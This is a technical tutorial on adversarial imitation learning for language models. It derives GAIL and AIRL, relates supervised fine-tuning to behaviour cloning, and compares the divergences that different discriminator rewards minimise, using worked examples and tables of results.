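# Adversarial imitation learning for language models

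## Text generation as imitation of an expert

Adversarial imitation learning trains a model to behave like an expert. A second model, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the first model's, and its output serves as the first model's training signal. The two models train in turns, and in theory the process ends when the discriminator does no better than chance. Researchers developed the method for control problems such as robotics and later applied it to language models, where the behaviour is text and the expert is the person or model that wrote the good answers.

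The method is a form of imitation learning, which suits tasks that people find easier to demonstrate than to score. In *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, Santana (2025) distinguishes rewards, which a human expert supplies by grading the learner's behaviour, from demonstrations, which the expert supplies by performing the task. ALVINN, a neural network that Dean Pomerleau trained in 1988 to steer a van, learned from demonstrations. Nobody has a good formula for sensible driving, but most drivers can demonstrate it. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) see the same difficulty with language models, since helpfulness is about as hard to put into a formula as good driving.

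### Writing as a series of decisions

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Control theory calls this a decision process, in which a policy picks an action in each state and a transition rule determines the next state. For text, the state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition simply appends that token. Sun and van der Schaar give the example of a model that starts from "The color of the sky". The policy picks "is", so the new state is "The color of the sky is", and then it picks "blue". The process stops when the policy picks a special end token or the text reaches the maximum length.

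The language model is itself the policy, because it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability in each state. The product of these probabilities along a response $y$ is the probability of the whole response to the prompt $x$:

$$q(y\mid x)=\prod_{t} q(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before the $t$-th. The letter $q$ denotes the policy's distribution over responses, and $p$ the expert's.

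Text is an unusually convenient setting in one respect. The result of appending a token is certain, whereas a van may skid, so anyone who has the model can sample as many responses as their computing power allows. But text generation, like driving, doesn't come with a reward. We can append "blue" to a sentence without learning whether it was a good choice. Sun and van der Schaar point out that the reward has to come from data even in mathematics, where a program can check a final answer.

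### Supervised fine-tuning is behaviour cloning

The plainest way to imitate does without a reward altogether. Developers collect demonstrations, each a prompt paired with the expert's response, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of every token the expert wrote, given the expert's own tokens before it. The loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\Big[\sum_t \log q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

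Control researchers have long used the term behaviour cloning for training a model to copy an expert's actions, which is how ALVINN learned to steer. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) shows that behaviour cloning is the same as ordinary language-model training when each beginning of an expert text is a state, the next token is the expert's action, and the loss at each step is the negative log-likelihood.

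The loss also has a reading in terms of distributions. As Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) show in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, the policy that minimises it also minimises the forward KL divergence, a measure of how far $q$ is from $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\right]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[\log p(y\mid x)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[\log q(y\mid x)]$$

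The first term on the right depends only on the expert, so changing the policy doesn't affect it. The rest is the SFT loss. Forward KL penalises a policy for giving too little probability to something the expert does. Suppose an expert gives answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time, while the policy gives A 99% of the time and B 1%. The forward KL is about 0.78 (in natural logarithms), with B contributing about 1.02 and A about −0.24.

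The forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, averages over the expert's responses, so the policy doesn't need to generate any. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) contrasts this with the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, which averages over the policy's responses.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, SFT would end at $q=p$, and in theory adversarial imitation would too. Every real model falls short of this, so the case for anything more elaborate than SFT depends on how the methods behave when $q$ still differs from $p$.

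According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of post-training, a few thousand worked examples are enough for SFT to teach a model the format and phrasing of a good answer, and developers should not skip it. The account also holds that imitation can teach what people can demonstrate but not what they can only judge, and that an imitator can at best match its demonstrator. An adversarial method that aims at the same $p$ has the same limit.

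### Continuing from a mistake

During SFT, the model predicts each token from text that the expert wrote, but in use it has to continue text that it wrote itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and they call the resulting buildup of mistakes compounding error.

A model computing 17 × 6 + 8 might write "17 × 6 = 112", which is ten too many. Competent solutions rarely contain such a line, so the demonstrations offer little guidance on what should follow it, and the model is likely to continue with "112 + 8 = 120". The second step is correct arithmetic on a wrong number, and any later step will start from 120. ALVINN had the same problem because human drivers stay close to the middle of the lane, so their demonstrations didn't show how to get back to it. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the response's length, although researchers disagree about how much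 this exposure bias harms real models.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how a model's earlier mistakes affect its later accuracy. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of a set of five-letter words. At every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models managed the first step almost perfectly, but even the best in this group, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. To find out why, the researchers edited the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were close to perfect when the history had no errors, but they too became less accurate when it did.

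Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right rather than continue the text in front of them. Or the models may have ignored their earlier answers because they worked out each turn afresh. Only the first explanation would support training a model on its own output, and the experiment does not show which is correct. Removing the history also helped the models that do not reason first, which gives the second explanation some support.

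These mistakes are whole answers in a conversation, whereas exposure bias strictly concerns single tokens, so the experiment is evidence by analogy. The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a counter the model only had to increase by one stayed accurate where the running total failed. Earlier errors can also influence answers outside arithmetic. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven openly available models on hard multiple-choice science questions after putting wrong answers into the conversation. More than 75% of the models' own wrong choices repeated one of those answers, though some repeats would occur by chance because a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options.

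### Rewards and the model's own responses

Reinforcement learning trains a policy on what the policy itself does. It needs a reward $r(x,y)$, a number that scores a response. Policy-gradient methods sample responses, score them, and make the high-scoring ones more probable. In the simplest version the update follows

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log q(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

where $\nabla$ marks the direction in which to change the model's parameters. The corresponding expression for SFT is $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[\nabla\log q(y\mid x)]$. The two differ only in where the responses come from and in the weight each response receives. Training on responses from the current policy is "on-policy"; SFT is off-policy.

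A raw reward is a poor guide by itself, because a score of 0.6 may be excellent on one prompt and dismal on another. Many algorithms therefore train a critic, a further network that predicts how much reward to expect, and reinforce only what beats the prediction. The critic is typically as large as the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), saves that memory. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and compares each with the others:

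$$A_j=\frac{r_j-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If one response out of four earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25. The good response gets an advantage $A$ of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6 each, and every token in a response shares that response's advantage. If all four earn the same reward, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the comparison. Because the advantages depend on this comparison, developers often sample far more responses per prompt than with other algorithms, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). GRPO drops the critic but still needs a source for the rewards $r_j$, so Zeng and colleagues' description of it as needing no estimated reward model is misleading.

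Most versions also subtract a KL penalty, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_0)$, where $q_0$ is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning (the starting model). Its purpose is to limit reward hacking, in which the policy raises the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. For a fixed reward, the best policy under the penalty is

$$q^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\; q_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

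The starting model's distribution thus shifts towards high-reward responses, slightly if $\beta$ is large and strongly if it is small. The penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model, whereas minimising the KL divergence in SFT moves it towards the expert.

### Getting a reward out of demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward under which the expert's behaviour would be optimal, and ordinary reinforcement learning can then train a policy on that reward. More than one reward always fits the expert's behaviour. For example, a reward that gives every response the same score makes any behaviour optimal, so each method has to add assumptions that rule out such useless solutions.

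The adversarial part comes from work on generating images. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained a generator against a discriminator and compared the pair to counterfeiters and police, each side improving until nobody can tell the fake notes from the real ones. If $D(y)$ is the discriminator's probability that a sample $y$ is real, the two networks play the game

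$$\min_q\max_D\;\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[\log D(y)]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[\log(1-D(y))]$$

The discriminator's updates raise $D$ on real samples and lower it on generated ones, while the generator's updates raise $D$ on generated ones. In practice, the researchers alternated single training steps between the two networks. With unlimited capacity, the game has one solution, in which the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly and $D$ equals ½ everywhere. The researchers also warned that a generator trained too long against an outdated discriminator can collapse into producing a few outputs repeatedly.

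The original generative adversarial networks had a generator that was differentiable from end to end, so gradients from the discriminator could train it directly. A language model chooses discrete tokens, and gradients can't pass through that choice. Adversarial imitation instead uses the discriminator's output as a reward and trains the language model with a policy-gradient algorithm such as GRPO.

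### What different experts make available

Whether imitation requires a discriminator depends on the expert. Human writers provide text but not the probabilities that they would have chosen other words, so $p$ can be observed only through samples, often just one per prompt.

A stronger model can supply text too, and developers who have its weights can also compute the probability it gives to every token, even in responses that the policy wrote and the stronger model never would have. They can then calculate the ratio $p/q$ directly instead of training a discriminator to estimate it. If the provider shows only the finished text, developers get no more information from a stronger model than from a human writer.

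Some demonstrations contain only a reference answer, such as the solution to a mathematics problem without the working. SFT on these teaches a model to state the answer immediately. The model has no expert reasoning to copy, although the reasoning is usually what developers want it to learn.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can use any text the expert has written, takes little compute, and is stable. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) examines whether on-policy training can still improve on SFT when demonstrations are the only data. Sampling from the policy adds no new information about the expert, so it is reasonable to doubt whether comparing the same demonstrations with whole responses sampled from the model would help.

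## How generative adversarial imitation learning works

Control researchers faced the same doubt a decade ago, because robots also learn from a fixed set of demonstrations. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) proposed the method now known as GAIL, and *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) still treats it as the seminal adversarial approach. GAIL is derived from inverse reinforcement learning, but it trains the policy directly.

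### From inferring a reward to matching behaviour

The usual way to rule out useless rewards, which Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out in detail, is to assume that the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. The bonus is the policy's causal entropy:

$$H(q)=\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(-\log q(a_t\mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

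Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually just below 1, makes later steps count less. Under this assumption a bad action is unlikely but always possible, so an occasional mistake by the expert doesn't contradict the model. A constant reward no longer explains the demonstrations, because the best policy under it would act as randomly as possible, which experts don't do.

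Ho and Ermon's starting problem is then

$$\min_r\;\Big[\max_q\big(\mathbb{E}_q[r]+H(q)\big)-\mathbb{E}_p[r]+\psi(r)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_q[r]$ is the total discounted reward the policy can expect and $\mathbb{E}_p[r]$ is the expert's. The inner maximum is ordinary reinforcement learning: it finds the best score that any policy could reach under $r$. The outer minimum looks for a reward under which the expert falls as little short of that score as possible. The regulariser $\psi$ is a penalty on the reward function itself, and most of the argument turns on how to choose it. (Ho and Ermon write all this with costs, which are negative rewards.)

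The next step replaces the policy with its occupancy measure, which records how often the policy visits each pair of state and action:

$$\rho_q(s,a)=q(a\mid s)\sum_t\gamma^t P(s_t=s\mid q)$$

The expected reward is then a sum, $\mathbb{E}_q[r]=\sum_{s,a}\rho_q(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. Apart from $\psi$, the reward affects the problem only through $\sum(\rho_q-\rho_p)\,r$, the difference between the policy's visits and the expert's, weighted by the reward.

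Suppose there is no regulariser and the policy is chosen before the reward. If the policy drives on the hard shoulder more often than the expert does, the reward can include an arbitrarily large penalty for doing so. Any other mismatch can be penalised in the same way, so the policy can avoid an unlimited loss only if $\rho_q=\rho_p$ everywhere. In the original problem the reward is chosen first, but the order does not change the answer. The minimax theorem applies because the possible occupancy measures form a convex set and the objective is concave in the occupancy measure and convex in the reward. The entropy bonus also makes the best policy for any given reward unique, so training on the recovered reward must lead back to the expert's occupancy measure.

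In optimisation terms, the rewards are Lagrange multipliers, which penalise the policy for deviating from the expert. Gleave and Toyer derive the same result for an older version of the method, in which the reward is a weighted sum of chosen features (for a van, perhaps speed and distance from the centre of the lane) and the policy only has to match the expert's average on each feature. Ho and Ermon in effect gave every state-action pair its own multiplier.

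With a regulariser the match becomes approximate. Reinforcement learning on the recovered reward now yields the policy that solves

$$\min_q\;\psi^*(\rho_p-\rho_q)-H(q),\qquad \psi^*(x)=\max_r\Big[\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)-\psi(r)\Big]$$

The convex conjugate $\psi^*$ of the reward penalty $\psi$ measures how far apart the two occupancy measures are. The choice of penalty therefore determines how distance is measured, and the policy can be learned without solving for the reward first.

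### The regulariser that produces a discriminator

Exact matching is useless with real data. A few dozen demonstrations cover a tiny part of a large environment, so the expert's estimated occupancy is zero nearly everywhere, and a policy that matched it exactly could never enter a state the demonstrations missed. Earlier methods avoided this by restricting the reward to combinations of a few features. These methods scale well, but they fail to imitate the expert unless someone has picked the features very carefully.

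Ho and Ermon's alternative allows any positive reward function and adjusts the penalty to the expert's data:

$$\psi(r)=\mathbb{E}_p\big[\,r-\log(1-e^{-r})\,\big]$$

This looks arbitrary until we write the reward as $r=-\log(1-D)$, where $D(s,a)$ lies between 0 and 1. Then $1-e^{-r}=D$, and the penalty becomes $\mathbb{E}_p[r-\log D]$. Inserting it into the definition of $\psi^*$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_p[r]-\mathbb{E}_q[r]-\mathbb{E}_p[r-\log D]=\mathbb{E}_p[\log D]+\mathbb{E}_q[\log(1-D)]$$

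The two $\mathbb{E}_p[r]$ terms cancel, and what remains is the objective of the generative adversarial networks of Goodfellow and colleagues, with state-action pairs in place of images. $D$ is a classifier's probability that a pair came from the expert. (In Ho and Ermon's own formulas it is the probability that the pair came from the policy.) The full game is

$$\min_q\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_p[\log D]+\mathbb{E}_q[\log(1-D)]-\lambda H(q)$$

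with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the entropy bonus.

### The ideal discriminator

Take a single state-action pair that makes up a share $p$ of the expert's behaviour and a share $q$ of the policy's. It contributes $p\log D+q\log(1-D)$ to the discriminator's objective. The derivative is $p/D-q/(1-D)$, which is zero when

$$D=\frac{p}{p+q}$$

This is a maximum because both logarithms are concave. The ideal discriminator's odds, $D/(1-D)$, equal the density ratio $p/q$, so its logit is the logarithm of that ratio.

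To find the value of the game, let $m=(p+q)/2$ be the even mixture of the two distributions, so that $p/(p+q)=\tfrac12\,p/m$. Substituting the ideal discriminator gives

$$\mathbb{E}_p\Big[\log\tfrac{p}{2m}\Big]+\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\log\tfrac{q}{2m}\Big]=-\log 4+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)=-\log 4+2\,\mathrm{JS}(p,q)$$

where the Jensen–Shannon divergence JS is half the sum of the two KL terms. It is zero only when $p=q$ and never exceeds $\log 2$, a ceiling that it reaches when the two distributions have nothing in common.

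For example, the earlier expert gave answer A 70% of the time and B 30%. If a policy gives A 99% of the time and B 1%, the ideal discriminator outputs $0.7/1.69\approx0.41$ for A and $0.3/0.31\approx0.97$ for B. The rewards $-\log(1-D)$ are about 0.53 for A and 3.43 for B, so the reward is over six times as large for the answer the policy gives too rarely. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the policy and the expert is about 0.10. As the policy shifts towards B, the two rewards converge, and both equal $\log 2$ when the policy matches the expert.

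*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) stresses that all of this assumes an ideal discriminator. Goodfellow and colleagues' proof of convergence also assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum in every round and that training adjusts the generator's distribution directly, when in practice it adjusts a network's weights. A real discriminator can only underestimate the divergence, because the ideal one maximises the expression. So if a discriminator does no better than chance, the policy may match the expert, or the discriminator may just be weak.

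### The training loop

Training starts with a set of expert trajectories, a policy and a discriminator. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the state-action pairs it visits.
2. Take one gradient step on the discriminator, raising $D$ on the expert's pairs and lowering it on the policy's.
3. Score the policy's pairs with $-\log(1-D)$ and take one reinforcement learning step, in which the weight on each action is the discounted sum of the rewards from that point on.

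For the third step, Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) because the gradient estimates are noisy and TRPO limits how much the policy can change in one round.

GAIL differs from behaviour cloning in that it sums over later rewards. When the van has drifted towards the verge, cloning has no expert actions to copy, but GAIL credits a turn back towards the lane because the states that follow look like the expert's. The policy discovers such turns by trial and error, without querying the expert.

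### Results on control tasks

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid figure run. They first trained an expert for each task on its true reward, then hid that reward and gave the imitation methods a limited number of the expert's trajectories, each about 50 state-action pairs long. GAIL and behaviour cloning trained the same small network from random weights. The table gives average scores under the true reward, where higher is better.

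| Task | Demonstrations | Behaviour cloning | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1 | 72 | 200 | 200 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 3,719 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Hopper | 25 | 3,384 | 3,561 | 3,571 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Ant | 25 | 3,236 | 4,133 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
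| Reacher | 4 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.1 |
| Reacher | 18 | −4.8 | −8.3 | −4.1 |

GAIL outperformed cloning most when demonstrations were scarce. With 25 trajectories, cloning nearly matched GAIL on Hopper, but on Humanoid it stayed below 60% of the expert's level even with 240. GAIL did not outperform cloning on Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. With four demonstrations, GAIL did worse there than a random policy, which scores about −43. A small entropy bonus raised GAIL's score to −32, still well below cloning's. Ho and Ermon set the entropy weight $\lambda$ to zero on the other eight tasks, so the entropy term was barely used in the experiments, though it is central to the derivation.

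The size of the gaps may depend partly on luck, because the averages for the larger locomotion tasks appear to come from 50 runs of a single trained policy rather than from repeated training. On Walker, a two-legged walking task, cloning scored 5,947 with 11 demonstrations but 1,264 with 18, which suggests that luck had a large effect. Still, luck is very unlikely to explain the same pattern on so many tasks.

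GAIL needed few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment. On Humanoid, it learned from as few as 4,000 expert state-action pairs and collected 50,000 of its own in each of 1,500 rounds, or 75 million in total, while behavioral cloning needed no interaction. Ho and Ermon said GAIL needs about as much interaction as TRPO needs to learn from the true reward, and suggested starting from a cloned policy to reduce it.

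### Recovering a reward that can be reused

When GAIL succeeds, its discriminator outputs ½ for every state and action, so the final reward is constant and can't be used to train a new policy. This is a limitation for anyone who wants more than the original policy, because that policy can fail when the environment changes, even though the expert's goal may stay the same.

A first step towards a lasting reward came from *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016), which showed that one form of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is equivalent to a generative adversarial network whose discriminator receives the generator's probabilities as an input. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a practical algorithm, AIRL. In its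 single-step form, the discriminator is

$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+q(a\mid s)}$$

The policy's probability $q(a\mid s)$ is known, so the network only has to learn $f$. The discriminator has the form $p/(p+q)$ with $e^f$ in place of $p$, so $f$ stands in for the logarithm of the expert's probability. When the policy matches the expert, $D$ is still ½ everywhere, but $f$ equals $\log p(a\mid s)$ and can distinguish good actions from bad ones.

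This $f$ is still a poor reward in a changed environment, because it encodes which action the expert prefers in each state without separating the goal from the route. Adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to any reward, where $s'$ is the next state and $\Phi$ is an arbitrary function, leaves the best policy unchanged. We therefore can't determine from demonstrations in a maze whether the reward is only for reaching the exit or also for each step along the left-hand passage. If someone then blocks that passage, an agent following the second reward will still go down it and hit the wall.

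Fu and colleagues' remedy was to split $f$ into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

Here $g$ depends only on the state, and $h$ captures the route-specific part. They proved that $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward also depends only on the state, the environment is deterministic, and its states are sufficiently interconnected.

They tested this by moving the wall in a maze after training, and only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently found the new route. They also trained on a four-legged "ant", then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A new policy trained on AIRL's reward learned to crawl with the hind legs and scored 130, compared with −59 for a policy transferred directly from GAIL and 316 for one trained on the true reward. When nothing changed between training and testing, AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well, but the state-only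 restriction lowered AIRL's score on HalfCheetah from 1,840 to 892.

### What changes when the actions are tokens

Appending a token has only one possible result, so generating text involves no random transitions. Gleave and Toyer show that causal entropy then equals the ordinary entropy of whole trajectories, which here are responses. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the expert model also simplifies to an energy-based model over trajectories, in which a response's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The total reward is then $\log p(y\mid x)$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

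Occupancy also becomes easier to interpret, because there is exactly one way to reach a given prefix of a response. If $\mu(x)$ is the probability of prompt $x$, the occupancy of a prefix together with its next token is

$$\rho_q\big((x,y_{<t}),\,y_t\big)=\gamma^{t-1}\,\mu(x)\,q(y_{\le t}\mid x)$$

This is the discounted chance that a response begins with those $t$ tokens. Two policies that agree on it for every prefix also assign the same probability to every finished response. The converse holds because a prefix's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all responses that begin with it. Matching occupancy measures is therefore equivalent to matching response distributions.

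In control tasks, two policies can have the same occupancy measure but different distributions over whole trajectories. For example, a driver who strictly alternates between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right can have the same occupancy measure as one who tosses a coin each time. In text generation, each state contains its whole history, so matching the expert's occupancy measure exactly also matches its distribution over complete responses. The two goals still differ when the match is imperfect, because a discriminator that scores every prefix weights errors differently from one that scores only complete responses. Fu and colleagues found that discriminators over whole trajectories overfitted their 50 demonstrations and gave a poor learning signal. Language model developers usually have thousands of demonstrations, but often only one per prompt, so their discriminators must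 generalise from the expert's answers to other prompts.

A developer can restart a language model's response from any prefix, for example by sampling twenty continuations from the fortieth token. A robot that falls over has to get up, because a physical experiment can't return to the moment before the fall. The 75 million interactions that Humanoid needed would also wear out a real machine, whereas generating text only takes computation.

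The number of possible actions, however, makes the problem harder for language models. Cartpole has two actions, and each Humanoid action consists of 17 continuous values. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and with 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{47}$ sequences of just ten. GAIL started from random weights and explored randomly, which would almost never produce a sensible paragraph. The discriminator would also reject every response with near certainty. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that $\log(1-D)$ is almost flat there, and a reward of $-\log(1-D)$ would be close to zero for every response, providing little signal for improving the policy.

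Adversarial imitation of text has to start from a pretrained model, preferably after SFT, whose responses already overlap with the expert's. This follows Ho and Ermon's suggestion of starting from a cloned policy. Their comparison with behavioral cloning is a poor guide to the gains to expect for text, because their cloning baseline had to learn to run from only a few thousand examples, whereas a pretrained model has been trained on an enormous amount of text before its first demonstration.

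AIRL's guarantee doesn't hold for text. Fu and colleagues' proof requires that every state be linked to every other through chains of states with a common predecessor, but prefixes form a tree, in which only continuations of the same prefix are linked. Any proposed $g$ can be made to fit the same $f$ by working outwards from the prompt and setting $h(s')=[f-g(s)+h(s)]/\gamma$. These values never conflict because each prefix has a single predecessor, so demonstrations can't identify the true $g$. AIRL was also built to handle changes in dynamics, which don't occur in text because appending a token works the same way everywhere. A reusable reward for text would instead have to carry over to new prompts or new policies. AIRL's method of giving the discriminator the policy's probabilities does transfer to text, and a language model computes those probabilities exactly.

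Two of the original motives for generative adversarial imitation learning apply fully to text. Text usually lacks a usable reward, and solving a complete reinforcement learning problem for every candidate reward would take too much compute with a large model. Unknown dynamics, which led Ho and Ermon to a method that needs no model of the environment, are no longer an issue, and the scarcity of demonstrations matters less after pretraining. Compounding error is still a reason to train on the policy's own responses. However, pretraining text includes many corrections and second attempts, so a language model that has made a mistake can usually recover more easily than a robot trained by behavioral cloning can from a state that no demonstration covered.

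## How the choice of divergence changes what is learned

GAIL minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence because of the regulariser Ho and Ermon chose, and other regularisers produce other divergences. The choice matters because policies do not match the expert exactly in practice, and which imperfect policy is closest to the expert depends on the divergence.

### Estimating a divergence from samples

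Most of the divergences in use belong to one family. An f-divergence takes the density ratio $p/q$ of each response, applies a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$, and averages the result over the policy's responses:

$$D_f(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[f\!\left(\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The ratio averages 1, so by Jensen's inequality the average of $f$ is at least $f(1)=0$. Choosing $f(u)=u\log u$ gives the forward KL, $f(u)=-\log u$ gives the reverse KL, and $f(u)=\tfrac12|u-1|$ gives the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities.

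If the expert is a person, nobody can calculate $p/q$ directly. But a convex function is the upper edge of all its tangent lines, $f(u)=\max_t[tu-f^*(t)]$, where $f^*$ is the convex conjugate (the operation that turned the reward penalty into a distance in GAIL's derivation). Letting a network $T(y)$ choose $t$ for each response gives a lower bound:

$$D_f(p\,\|\,q)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[T(y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[f^*(T(y))]$$

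We can estimate the right-hand side using only samples from the expert and the policy, so we can train $T$ to maximise it. The best choice is $T=f'(p/q)$, and *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* (2022) notes that the bound is then exact under mild conditions. Setting $T=\log D$ and $f^*(t)=-\log(1-e^t)$ gives GAIL's objective, up to a constant.

In 2019 two groups independently used this bound to classify the existing imitation methods. In *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) described behaviour cloning as minimising the forward KL and GAIL as minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They also showed that DAgger, in which the expert labels the states that the policy visits, minimises an upper bound on the total variation distance. In *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning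 Methods*, Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) reported that AIRL minimises the reverse KL, and found a regulariser for Ho and Ermon's framework that yields any chosen f-divergence.

### Three responses and two policies

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The expert gives each of two good ones 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. One policy spreads its probability evenly over all three. Another concentrates on the first good response, with probabilities of 96%, 2% and 2%. The divergences from the expert, in natural logarithms, are:

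| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Concentrated (0.96, 0.02, 0.02) | 1.24 | 0.58 | 0.17 |

Only the reverse KL is lower for the concentrated policy than for the spread one. The concentrated policy's forward KL is 1.24, and nearly all of it comes from the second response, which the expert gives 24.5 times as often as the policy does. The reverse KL gives little weight to that response because it averages over the policy's own responses. For the spread policy, the largest term in the reverse KL comes from the bad response, which that policy gives a third of the time.

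Researchers call the forward KL mass-covering and the reverse KL mode-seeking. The concentrated policy that the reverse KL produces would be better for someone who wants one good answer, since it gives the bad response no more often than the expert does. But someone who samples twenty answers to get a range of ideas would mostly get the same answer from it.

### Which divergence a reward reduces

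In practice, developers usually train an ordinary classifier and convert its output into a reward, rather than training a different $T$ for each divergence. The conversion formula determines the divergence. In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) proved which formula corresponds to which divergence.

Any f-divergence can also be written with the ratio upside down, as $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[g(q/p)]$ with $g(t)=t\,f(1/t)$. Its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters is

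$$\nabla\sum_y p\;g\!\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)=\sum_y g'\!\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)\nabla q=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[g'\!\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)\nabla\log q\right]$$

A policy-gradient step follows $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[r\,\nabla\log q]$ and treats the reward $r$ as fixed, so setting $r=-g'(q/p)$ makes it a gradient descent step on the divergence. Adding a constant to the reward does not change this gradient, because $\nabla\log q$ averages to zero under the policy.

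If the reward is the logit, then $r=\log(p/q)=-\log t$, where $t=q/p$. This gives $g'(t)=\log t$, which integrates to $g(t)=t\log t$ apart from terms that don't affect the result, so $\mathbb{E}_p[g(q/p)]$ is the reverse KL. If the reward is $D$ itself, then $r=1/(1+t)$ and $g(t)=-\log\frac{1+t}{2}$, so the divergence is $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)$, where $m$ is the even mixture $(p+q)/2$. The table lists the common cases for an ideal discriminator, ignoring constant factors.

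| Reward | In terms of $p/q$ | Range | Divergence reduced | Lower in the example for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$ | $\log(p/q)$ | unbounded | $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)$, reverse KL | concentrated |
| $\log D$ | $-\log(1+q/p)$ | below 0 | $\mathrm{KL}(m\,\Vert\,p)$ | concentrated |
| $-\log(1-D)$ | $\log(1+p/q)$ | above 0 | Jensen–Shannon | spread |
| $D$ | $\frac{p/q}{1+p/q}$ | 0 to 1 | $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,m)$ | nearly equal |
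| $\frac{D}{1-D}$ | $p/q$ | above 0 | $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)$, forward KL | spread |

Two rewards that look interchangeable can thus have different effects. Both $\log D$ and $-\log(1-D)$ increase with the discriminator's output $D$, and researchers have used both under the name GAIL. In the example, the divergence for $\log D$ is 0.24 for the spread policy and 0.12 for the concentrated one, whereas the Jensen–Shannon divergence is lower for the spread policy. Ghasemipour and colleagues describe GAIL's reward as $\log D$ and its divergence as Jensen–Shannon, which doesn't fit the theorem.

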